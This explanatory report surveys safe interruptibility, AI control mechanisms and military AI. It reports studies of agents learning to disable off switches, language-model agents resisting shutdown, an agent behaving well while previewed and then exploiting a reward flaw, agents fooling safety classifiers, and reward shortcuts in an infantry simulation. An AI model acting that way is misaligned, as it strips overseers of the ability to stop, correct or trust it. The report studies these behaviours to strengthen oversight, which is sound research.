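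A learning agent is safely interruptible if an operator's interruptions don't teach it to avoid or seek them. "Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does not. A small change fixes Sarsa: calculate the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it. The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state.

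That last condition conflicts with a reliable stop button. If the operator always stops the robot at the same place, it never learns the value of continuing. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore the button occasionally, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Under one of their schedules, the probability can be 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits to the state, or 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not on a hospital ward. A real system should obey every time, even though it then loses the mathematical guarantee.

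The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct. If the operator stops the robot because the outdoor route is dangerous, but the reward leaves out that danger, Q-learning will keep sending the robot outside. The property protects the operator's ability to stop the robot, but the operator will have to do so every time.

Ignoring interference can be a mistake in other ways. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested four learning methods on two small grid tasks. In one, the agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, but this made many of its later moves random and its goal harder to reach.

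| Learning method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using its own policy's next action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action that actually followed | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which keep whichever policies earn most | Yes | No |

A method that accounts for changes to its actions avoids the whisky but also disables the switch. The designer can get the right behaviour in both tasks by choosing whether to record each change as the agent's own action or as an event in the world, but only if somebody has considered every change.

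### From tables to deep networks

Orseau and Armstrong's proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover the case where estimates are stored in a table and each update changes one entry. Updating a neural network changes its estimates for many states at once, so the proofs don't apply to networks. The evidence for networks comes from experiments, most of them small.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two deep RL agents to cross a grid through a corridor where they had a 50% chance of being interrupted. A button beside a longer path disabled the interruptions. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored the button. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press it. This fits the theory, but Rainbow behaved well only after the researchers changed its code to learn from the action it took instead of the one it had proposed. Orseau and Armstrong left open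 whether all methods that search directly for a policy can be made safe in this way, and developers often use such methods to train large language models.

A robot can learn to avoid interruptions even if its learning is switched off while they happen. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) gives the example of a robot that locks a door for unrelated reasons, keeps the operator out, and collects more reward because the trial lasts longer. The paper proposes continuing the task in a simulation after an interruption, so that the robot still collects the reward it would have earned. The simulation must be good enough for the robot to learn from.

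A newer approach, described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), changes the reward. Cullen and colleagues trained deep RL agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length at random while doing their task nearly as well as possible. An agent with no preference for longer runs has less reason to resist being switched off. So far, the results come from gridworlds.

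Language-model agents have resisted shutdown in controlled experiments, but these experiments don't show that such behaviour is common, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building stop and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. It also recommends intermediate steps, such as slowing, pausing or isolating the agent. Stopping an agent may not undo its effects, just as stopping a pump doesn't remove the drug already in the patient, and the Consensus says somebody must be responsible for undoing them.

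### Learning from refusals and rewarding acceptance

Developers sometimes want a system to learn from overrides, because an override can be a sign that something was wrong. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF, which gives a robot a negative reward each time a human starts to intervene. The operator only has to step in when something looks wrong, without demonstrating the right action.

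But the penalty may fall on the wrong action. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real takeovers and found that the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. People had stepped in after progress stalled or went backwards. If a nurse stops a pump at three o'clock because the patient has been getting worse for an hour, a penalty on the three o'clock dose misses the earlier decisions that caused the decline.

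A developer might reward a system whenever its users accept a recommendation, because acceptance is easy to record and is known long before the patient's outcome. Suppose doctors accept 90% of familiar doses and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and that in some cases the unfamiliar dose is better. A system that earns 1 point for each acceptance will learn to recommend the familiar dose in every case. The acceptance rate will rise, which looks like success, but the system will only be repeating the doctors' habits.

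The same reward can also favour mistakes that people don't notice. In the earlier example, a reviewer with 200 recommendations an hour caught only 25% of the wrong ones, so a wrong recommendation would earn the point three times out of four. If the system also learns how to word its advice, the reward will favour whatever wording gets approval.

Langlois and Everitt show how supervision can fail in a toy task where a supervisor previewed the agent's behaviour in a simulation. The method that maximised total reward learned to behave well in the preview and then exploit a flaw in the reward during the real task. Q-learning earned less reward, but it tried to exploit the flaw in both the preview and the real task, so the supervisor caught it every time.

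Developers can account for refusals without rewarding the system for getting its advice accepted. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows that the best recommendation can differ from the best decision when people follow advice only some of the time. Suppose one plan needs two approvals and does 10 units of good, while another needs one approval and does 6, and neither does any good without full approval. If operators grant each approval independently half the time, the first plan does 2.5 units of good on average and the second does 3. The second plan is the better advice, although the first would be the better decision if approval were certain. This calculation still measures success by the outcome. A developer can estimate the approval rate from records and keep it fixed during training, so that the system gains nothing by learning to influence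 it.

### When operators and the system learn together

Operators also learn. After some months with a system, they know roughly when to distrust it, but an update can make that knowledge outdated. "Co-learning" is the idea that people and the system should adapt to each other deliberately, by exchanging explanations and corrections.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated this for an imaginary cyberattack on a coastal city's air defences. An operator and an AI system had an hour to judge whether the military advantage would justify the expected harm to civilians, such as cut hospital data links. Equations described how the operator's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared understanding, the operator's trust, the AI's authority and the operator's workload affected one another. For example, authority changed at the rate

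$$0.45 \times \text{trust} + 0.35 \times \text{shared understanding} - 0.25 \times \text{uncertainty}$$

In the first half hour of the simulation, expertise and competence rose and the AI gained authority. Trust then collapsed faster than the oversight process could reduce the AI's autonomy. The plan's advantage outweighed its expected harm for only 44% of the hour, so the team would have had to delay, change or abandon the attack.

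No people took part, and the researchers chose the constants. At the starting values (0.40 for trust, 0.25 for shared understanding and 0.35 for uncertainty), the last two terms cancel. Unless shared understanding fell or uncertainty rose, this equation would therefore reduce the AI's authority only if trust dropped below zero. A separate workload limit could also reduce that authority, but the slow response may be largely due to the chosen numbers. Maathuis and Cools consider the model effective because it reproduces the behaviour expected under military doctrine, but they had built much of that doctrine into the equations.

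In an experiment where people worked with a robot on a simulated search-and-rescue task, structured co-learning helped them understand the robot but didn't necessarily improve the team's performance.

### Limiting what the controller can do

Developers can also limit what a controller does regardless of what it has learned, most simply by capping each action. If separate software reduces any pump rate above 5 units an hour to 5, no fault in the controller's network can produce a higher rate. This assumes that the software works and that 5 units an hour is safe for every patient. The cap also prevents the rare patient who needs a higher dose from getting it. It doesn't limit the total dose, since 5 units an hour for a day is 120 units. If the pump keeps learning, its records must contain the dose the patient received. Otherwise, the network may learn that a request for 50 units has the mild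 effects of 5.

Limits on results are harder to guarantee than limits on settings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that could always keep a setting within its range but needed a model to predict whether the setting would later make the water too warm. Several networks made each prediction, and the system rejected an action if their average plus a margin for disagreement exceeded the limit. Suppose the limit is 7.5°C, the networks predict 7.0°C on average with a standard deviation of 0.3°C, and the margin is two standard deviations. The total is 7.6°C, so the system rejects the action. The limit holds if the predictions are right, but a wider margin rules out more good actions.

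A shield replaces the learned prediction with a calculation from a formal rule. Suppose a robot must not hit a wall. Each second, it can keep its speed or change it by 1 metre per second, and it then travels for a second at the resulting speed. At 3 metres per second, it needs 3 metres to stop, because it travels 2 metres, then 1, then none. At 4 metres per second, it needs 6. The shield calculates in advance every combination of speed and distance from which the robot can still stop, and blocks any action that would take the robot outside this set. If the robot is 8 metres from the wall at 3 metres per second, the shield lets it keep its speed, which leaves 5 metres when it needs 3, but blocks it from speeding up, which would leave 4 metres when it needs 6.

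The shield guarantees that the robot never hits the wall, even while it is learning, provided the model of the brakes is right. A wet floor could make that model wrong. Designers can allow for this by assuming poor brakes, but the robot will then be slower. The calculation also takes a great deal of computing when the state includes dozens of measurements, and the shield protects only against what the rule covers.

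Some developers train a network to recognise and block dangerous actions when they can't write a formal rule. This is weaker than a formal rule because the controller may learn to fool the network. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled such a network. They also warn that an agent trained with overrides may come to rely on them, so removing them after training could be dangerous.

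Constrained RL puts the limit into the training. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost, such as hours of dangerously low blood pressure, stays below a limit *d*. A common method is to maximise

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

where *C*(π) is the policy's expected cost. The algorithm raises the penalty λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. If training succeeds and conditions stay the same, the policy respects the limit on average. But an average of 0.1 dangerous hours per patient allows one patient in a hundred to have ten.

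Constrained RL needs less knowledge of the environment than a shield, but the agent usually breaks the limit while learning to respect it. In one of Leike and colleagues' tasks, two agents could read their distance from water that would destroy them. Both learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times first. Neither algorithm was designed to use constraints, so a constrained algorithm should do better, though it would still need a simulator or a cautious starting policy to avoid early accidents. Carmel and Katz penalise bad actions without setting a limit, and warn that too strong a penalty can interfere with training.

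### Handing over control

In run-time assurance, a monitor lets the learned controller run until the system nears a safety limit, then switches to a simpler backup controller that engineers have checked thoroughly. Suppose a drone must stay above 100 metres. The backup needs 60 metres to pull out of the steepest dive, and the drone can fall another 20 metres between two checks by the monitor. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at 180 metres.

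Engineers can rely on this without knowing anything about the network, but only if the monitor, the height sensor and the backup all work. With a single switching height, the learned controller can't use the air between 100 and 180 metres even in level flight. Some jobs also have no safe backup. A drone can climb, but a pump that stops giving a vasopressor may kill the patient. People can be the backup if they have enough time to react, as in flight tests of learned pilots with a human safety pilot aboard.

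When a decision can wait, the system can ask a person before it acts. *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose when to ask. A simulator runs the controller normally from a given moment, then repeats the run with the next few actions replaced by random ones. The average loss of reward shows how critical the moment is. The safety margin is the number of random actions the controller could take before the loss is likely to pass a chosen limit.

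These simulations are too slow to run during use, so the researchers prepare a table that links the margin to a quick estimate. The estimate is the expected reward under the policy minus the expected reward after the worst single action, much like the weight VIPER uses to choose training examples. In the video game Beamrider, looking at the 5% of moments with the smallest margins could have prevented 47% of the agent's losses.

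That is a good use of a reviewer's time, but more than half of the losses would remain. The figure is also an upper limit, because the reviewer has to notice the problem and know a better action. The quick estimate comes from the controller's own predictions, so it can miss a danger the controller doesn't detect. For example, KataGo would probably not have triggered a review while its opponent was surrounding its ring of stones.

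Developers can also freeze the system that is in use and train a copy. They test the copy, perhaps let it make recommendations that nobody sees, and install it only if it passes. Every version in use has then passed the same tests, and staff can go back to the previous version. The method works only if the tests resemble real use, and it makes the system adapt more slowly. The delay may do little harm, as with the children's hospital forecasts, where monthly retraining did almost as well as weekly. The delay matters more against an enemy who changes tactics every few days. Regulators can approve some kinds of update in advance, which removes part of the delay.

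Batches also give people time to inspect the overrides before the system learns from them. But deleting the interrupted runs can also bias the training. If operators stop only the runs that are going badly, the remaining records will make the route look safer than it is.

### How Google's cooling system took control

Google's data-centre cooling combines several of these methods. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings, which operators checked and applied. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy, but critics objected that nobody had peer-reviewed the result or could reproduce it.

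The operators said the system had taught them useful practices, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe its successor, which acts by itself. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chooses the best combination that meets its safety limits. They list eight safeguards:

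- The system discards actions when it has low confidence in its predictions.
- It checks each action against the operators' limits, and the data centre's own control system checks it again.
- A monitor watches continuously for broken limits.
- If the AI breaks a limit, the plant automatically moves to a neutral state.
- Control passes over smoothly, to avoid sudden changes.
- The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
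- The ordinary on-site rules remain available as a backup.
- Operators can take over at any time, and their commands override the AI's.

The automatic handover happens after the AI has broken a limit, whereas strict run-time assurance would act before that happened. Handing over afterwards is reasonable in a building that warms up slowly, where a small breach does little harm, but it wouldn't suit an aircraft near the ground.

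Google also limited the new system to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later. Gamble and Gao report that efficiency was 12% better than before AI control at launch and about 30% better nine months later. They attribute the improvement to the growing amount of training data. But they compare the system with past performance, without a control group, so changes in weather or equipment could explain part of the gain.

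Luo and colleagues worked with the equipment company Trane to run a stronger test in two sets of commercial buildings. Their system chose from 100,000 sampled actions at a time and retrained every day. It controlled the cooling on alternate days, and Trane's usual rules controlled it on the others, so both ran in similar weather. Energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. These savings are much smaller than Google's 30%, but the buildings differ from Google's, and their cooling needs vary more as people come and go.

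Specialists disagree about whether Google's system uses reinforcement learning (RL). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the system as RL because it found no public primary source showing that the controller uses RL instead of predictive control, which plans ahead with a model. Luo and colleagues, many of them from Google and DeepMind, say their RL algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. Either label is defensible for a network that predicts the results of many possible actions and then picks one. Predictive control on its own cut cooling costs by 17.9% in a better-documented trial at Google.

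### When fixed rules overrule good decisions

A cap on a setting limits what the system may do. Developers also write rules that replace a system's answer, and these can do harm. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) measured the effect of such rules on a frozen language model that applied written policies on matters such as data protection and purchasing. For each of 600 tasks, the model found the relevant passages and decided whether something was forbidden, allowed on conditions or in need of human review. A deterministic layer, which always gives the same output for the same input, then compared the passages with the task and could change the decision.

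The layer changed 401 of the 600 decisions. It corrected 181 wrong decisions, made 137 correct ones wrong, and replaced 83 wrong ones with different wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 61.2%, but the results varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Correct without the rules | Correct with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about policy | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Checking compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% |
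| Classifying risk | 70.7% | 47.3% |
| Detecting conflicts between policies | 40.7% | 100% |

The correct answer to all 150 conflict tasks was "needs review", so a rule that always gave this answer would also have scored 100% on them. The rules gained 89 correct answers on these tasks but lost 45 on the other 450, where accuracy fell from 58.2% to 48.2%, for a net gain of 44.

These figures may not apply to real organisations. The policies were short and mostly invented, one expert wrote the correct answers, and the researchers had used the same tasks while developing the system. Reusing the tasks would normally inflate the rules' scores, which makes their poor results on risk more striking.

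Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that fixed rules should decide only where a policy is explicit, for example where it forbids something outright or requires a document that is missing. Code can check whether a purchase exceeds a spending limit, but deciding whether a supplier is "high risk" usually takes judgement. Before switching the rules on, a developer can run them on past cases and count how many correct answers they would overturn for each kind of task.

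## Which kinds of system do armed forces use, and what has happened?

Most documented military AI in service either follows written rules or uses a model that developers trained and then froze. Air-defence batteries have relied on hand-written rules for decades. Networks trained on labelled images help analysts find vehicles in satellite pictures, and language models now help staff sort intelligence. Policies trained by reinforcement learning have flown fighter aircraft and planned air strikes, but the public evidence for them comes from tests and simulators.

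| Type of system | Where its behaviour comes from | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | Rules written by engineers | Patriot missile batteries | In service |
| Object recognition | Labelled images | Software that finds vehicles in satellite pictures | In service |
| Language model | Text, examples and reward | Claude, used with American targeting software | In service |
| Air combat controller | Reward in a simulator | Agents that flew an F-16 and a Gripen | Flight tests |
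| Mission planner | Reward in a simulator | Planners for air strikes and infantry squads | Prototypes |

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software compares the speed, height and direction of each radar track with criteria that engineers wrote, and it doesn't learn from data. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard.

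The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. Britain's Ministry of Defence (2004) gives the findings of its inquiry in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered such missiles worldwide and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery sent an electronic identification query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

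Ten days later, Patriot software reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes how a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired without a separate order and hit an American F/A-18. A person had approved the shot in the first case, so requiring approval would not have been enough to prevent both.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, probably all successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The board also found that the army had trained operators to trust the software, and it recommended giving them more control.

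Because the criteria were written rules, an engineer who read them before the war could have seen that they were too broad for Iraq and narrowed them without retraining anything. The rules didn't help the crew, who saw only a symbol on a screen and had a minute to notice the fault.

### Recognising objects and faces

Supervised models instead turn images and messages into facts that people or rules can act on. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars, ship-tracking signals and social media. Image models detect and track vehicles and buildings, and users write rules for when to send an alert. An officer might ask for an alert whenever more than ten vehicles gather at a depot. Anyone can read that rule, but the count comes from an opaque network, which may mistake lorries for tanks or miss vehicles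 under camouflage.

Clearview AI sells a narrower system that identifies faces. The company says it has collected 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media, and it has offered its services to Ukraine. Wood and colleagues consider the system's overall reliability unclear. The size of the collection makes even rare errors a problem. If the software wrongly matched a face with one photograph in 100 million, each search would return about 100 photographs of strangers.

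Little public evidence exists on such products. Much of what is known about MetaConstellation comes from Palantir, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutinizing it.

### Learned pilots

In 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs flying a simulated F-16 in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. The winning agent, trained by Heron Systems with reinforcement learning, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. But the simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can do. The agent also tended to make head-on gun attacks, which air force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

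DARPA then moved learned agents into the X-62A, an F-16 that engineers had modified to imitate other aircraft. Agents first flew it in December 2022 against simulated opponents. Those flights had no major problems, although the test team found some differences from the simulator. In September 2023 an agent flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reports 21 test flights in all and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software.

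The X-62A's safety software could disconnect the agent if the aircraft exceeded set limits, a form of run-time assurance. Safety pilots aboard could also take over at any moment, but they never needed to during the dogfights. The flights show that a learned controller can manoeuvre close to another aircraft within safety limits. Because DARPA didn't say who won, they don't show that the controller fights better than a person.

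Long-range combat differs because the opponent appears only on sensors and the data may be incomplete. In *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), the Swedish manufacturer reports three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025 with Centaur, an agent that the German defence company Helsing trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Centaur manoeuvred the Gripen E and signalled to the pilot when to fire, while the pilot could take back control. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D, and the testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle.

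The Gripen E's flight-control software is separate from its tactical software, so engineers can replace an agent like Centaur without changing the flight-control code. Saab gave no count of software changes comparable to DARPA's.

As far as the published accounts show, engineers in both programmes changed the agents' software on the ground, and the software didn't modify itself in flight. But each change still made the earlier flights weaker evidence about the next version.

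### Planning an air strike

Military researchers have long studied reinforcement learning for planning, often under the name approximate dynamic programming. *A review of approximate dynamic programming applications within military operations research* (Rempel and Cai, 2021) covers 18 decision-support applications in defence. The successful deployments it cites were civilian, such as scheduling lorry drivers, planning locomotives and managing spare parts.

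Two prototypes from November 2026 show how far the military work has progressed. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) describes CONCORD, a planner for air strikes. CONCORD proposes a course of action, the military term for a candidate plan. Each plan sets how to suppress the air defences, which routes to fly, which weapons to use and when to turn back. The planner can also recommend standing down. Crewed aircraft must survive with enough fuel and stay out of closed airspace.

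A rule that plans may break a limit at most 5% of the time can mean two things. In an example from the paper, a planner faces two equally likely situations, A and B, and has three options.

| Option | Reward | Limit broken in A | Limit broken in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky plan | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious plan | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Stand down | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

If the 5% risk limit applies to the average across both situations, the best choice is the cautious plan in both, for a reward of 0.8. But aircrew who fly in situation B then face twice the permitted risk. If the limit applies to each situation separately, the planner has to stand down in B, and the average reward falls to 0.55.

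A learner also has to discover these risks. It takes 59 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a plan breaks a limit no more than 5% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A learner that avoids anything risky may never run those trials. It will then have a perfect safety record only because it stands down every time.

Bagci and colleagues compared several learners in the commercial wargame simulator *Command: Modern Operations*. They trained each learner three times on 8,000 missions across five scenarios, then tested each resulting policy on 200 new variations of every scenario. One learner, PPO, maximised only reward. Another, PPO-Lag, had a limit on its average number of violations. The researchers' own method, HardNet-PPO, uses five supervised classifiers to predict the risk of each plan and rejects the plan if any of them predicts too much risk. The table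 gives the results when each policy recommended its most likely plan.

| Planner | Missions that broke a limit | Missions it declined to fly or cut short | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 44.2% | 0% | 0.686 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.4% | 26.7% | 0.581 |
| HardNet-PPO | 0.5% | 26.3% | 0.574 |
| Fixed rule | 31.3% | 0.4% | 0.488 |
| Always stand down | 0% | 100% | 0.340 |

PPO's poor record comes largely from its reward, which didn't penalise entering closed airspace. Those entries made up 1,000 of its 1,325 violations. PPO-Lag did as well as HardNet-PPO on recommended plans. But a planning tool might also offer alternatives, and when the researchers sampled plans from each policy's full range, PPO-Lag broke a limit in 5.8% of missions, compared with 0.6% for HardNet-PPO.

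The fixed rule first sends aircraft to suppress the defences, then attacks from a distance along the safest-looking route at cruising height. It broke no limits in one scenario but lost crewed aircraft in 194 of 200 missions in another. Those losses are weaker evidence for learning than they may seem, because the researchers had written the rule for an earlier set of scenarios and didn't adapt it. The learners had trained on all five scenarios, so the test doesn't show how a learned planner would handle a kind of mission it hadn't trained on.

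In two scenarios, HardNet-PPO was so cautious that it mostly missed safe and effective plans. During training, each violation stopped it from trying uncertain plans in that scenario for about 20 missions. In one scenario, two of its three runs attacked in only 58 and 64 of 1,200 exploratory missions, and nearly all of those attacks broke a limit. Both ended up recommending that the aircraft stay at home. The third run found, by chance, a low-level route that broke no limits in 200 tests. Since nobody dies in a simulator, a developer could allow far more failures there and might find such plans more reliably.

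A useless plan can also pass safety checks. One HardNet-PPO policy sent aircraft to fire missiles from a distance without suppressing the defences. In 200 missions, it broke no limits but destroyed no targets. An otherwise identical plan that included suppression destroyed 87% of the target value.

In 72 of 105 tests, a trained policy gave the same plan for all 200 variations of a scenario. A short table of scenarios and plans, like the table of interceptor thresholds, could have held much of what the networks had learned. Bagci and colleagues haven't yet tested CONCORD with planning staff. Its stated limits protect aircrew and airspace but not civilians.

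### Planning an infantry attack

The other prototype shows that the problem is much harder on the ground. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army project to give junior leaders a planning tool that runs on a local computer costing about $5,000. A squad of about ten simulated soldiers had to find and destroy a similar enemy squad in a mock village. Results had to arrive within six hours because small units often have no more time than that to plan.

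Corbett tried five training set-ups, which took between 155 and 229 minutes each. All met the time limit, but none produced a squad that could complete the mission, and four produced squads that killed no enemy soldiers. Corbett thinks the learner settled too early on a poor strategy, and concludes that reinforcement learning alone is probably not enough for this job.

The rewards may have encouraged that strategy. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, plus 0.45 for each soldier killed, or about 9.5 in total. Moving closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points per decision, and an episode could last 5,000 steps. Three set-ups averaged between 7.75 and 8.66 points without a kill. Approaching the enemy is the only other listed way to earn points, so the squad could earn nearly as much without fighting as it would by destroying the enemy. The boat-racing program had used a similar shortcut.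 The only set-up that produced kills gave no points for killing individual soldiers. In that set-up, the squad killed an average of one enemy soldier per episode and lost an average of one of its own every two episodes.

Corbett proposes starting from the leader's own plan and letting the algorithm improve on it. The Army hasn't tested this yet. The algorithm wouldn't have to search a huge area at random, but it might stay too close to the leader's plan to correct its mistakes.

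### Teaching a program proportionality

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects (distinction). They must not attack even a military target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate (proportionality).

In *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations based on SARSA and PPO Models*, Maathuis (2026) trained two kinds of reinforcement learner, SARSA and PPO, to classify simulated attacks. The rewards encoded experts' rules, and one version counted psychological harm to civilians as well as physical damage. SARSA's rewards settled quickly, but its accuracy was limited. PPO took longer to train and classified the attacks with high accuracy in both versions.

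High accuracy here means agreement with the rules the researchers supplied. If experts can write those rules down, a program could apply them directly, and officers could read each step. People still have to judge the harder question of how many civilian deaths a given advantage could justify, because a learner can only reproduce the answer built into its reward.

Language models have no such rules built in as a reward for each target, so researchers have to test which targets they choose. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 act as countries in 90 simulated crises. All three selected civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones.

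A test that asked about one strike at a time could miss this rise. Drinkall used standard versions of models that are now old and makes no prediction about military versions, which may have different instructions and training. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about systems in service today, but the differences between models are a reason to test each one separately, including over long exchanges.

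Such tests matter because armed forces have already bought language models for planning. Drinkall lists Thunderforge, an American programme that drafts plans and runs simulated battles under human oversight. It began in 2025 with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The Pentagon also signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that year.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and the American campaign was called Operation Epic Fury. That day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes the lower count to a United Nations mission. Iranian state media reported the higher count, of children and teachers.

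The best-supported explanation is an outdated record. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the agency's data still labelled it a military target. But it had been fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016, and satellite pictures showed a sports field and brightly painted walls.

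A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a compatible conclusion, that the school was the missile's intended point of impact, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report isn't binding. By mid-September the American government had neither directly accepted responsibility nor released the Pentagon's findings.

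AI's role in the strike is still disputed. The software in question, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sensors and helps officers identify and manage targets. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but doesn't directly create targets. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike and that human error probably did.

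Later reports described a larger role for software. In September, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. The officials described old intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. These accounts could all be true, because software can recommend a site that its database lists as military, and an officer can then approve it.

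None of these accounts describes a system that changed its own policy during the campaign, or one that had learned from reward which targets to attack. Claude's developers used some reinforcement learning to train it, but the known fault lay in the data, and a two-line readable rule that relied on the same record would have made the same mistake. Minab is therefore poor evidence against adaptive controllers in particular.

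Old records become dangerous when used to select many targets. If, hypothetically, 1% of military sites passed into civilian use each year, about 10% of records left unchecked for ten years would be wrong. A list of 1,000 such targets would contain nearly 100 civilian sites. A more accurate model wouldn't prevent these errors unless it also used recent evidence.

Some of that evidence may have been available. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarised a CNN report based on three sources. They said the Pentagon's targeting platform had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, but officials had ignored the warnings for "expediency". A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database. If that is right, a simple rule about the age of records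 and a tool for spotting changes both worked, but neither could stop the strike.

Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the attack failed to meet basic targeting standards, since officers should treat an initial image as only a starting point. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Such errors predate AI. In 1999 the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting air strike killed three people.

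That precedent supports the officials who blame people, but it doesn't rule out the software as a contributing cause. Software that proposes targets faster leaves less time to check each one unless the staff grows too. At a hearing in September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is consistent with what CNN's sources described, but it doesn't establish how this strike happened.

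Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A tool that compares each record with new satellite pictures could well have flagged the school, but officials could dismiss its warnings to save time, as they can with other warnings. A stronger safeguard would keep an old target off the list until a named officer has recorded a new check.

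### Speed and adaptive enemies

Supporters of learned systems argue that wars are becoming too fast for staffs to manage unaided. Corbett expects both sides to use AI and decision times to shrink, which would put a unit without AI at a disadvantage. American doctrine has long drawn on the idea that the side that observes, decides and acts faster will usually win.

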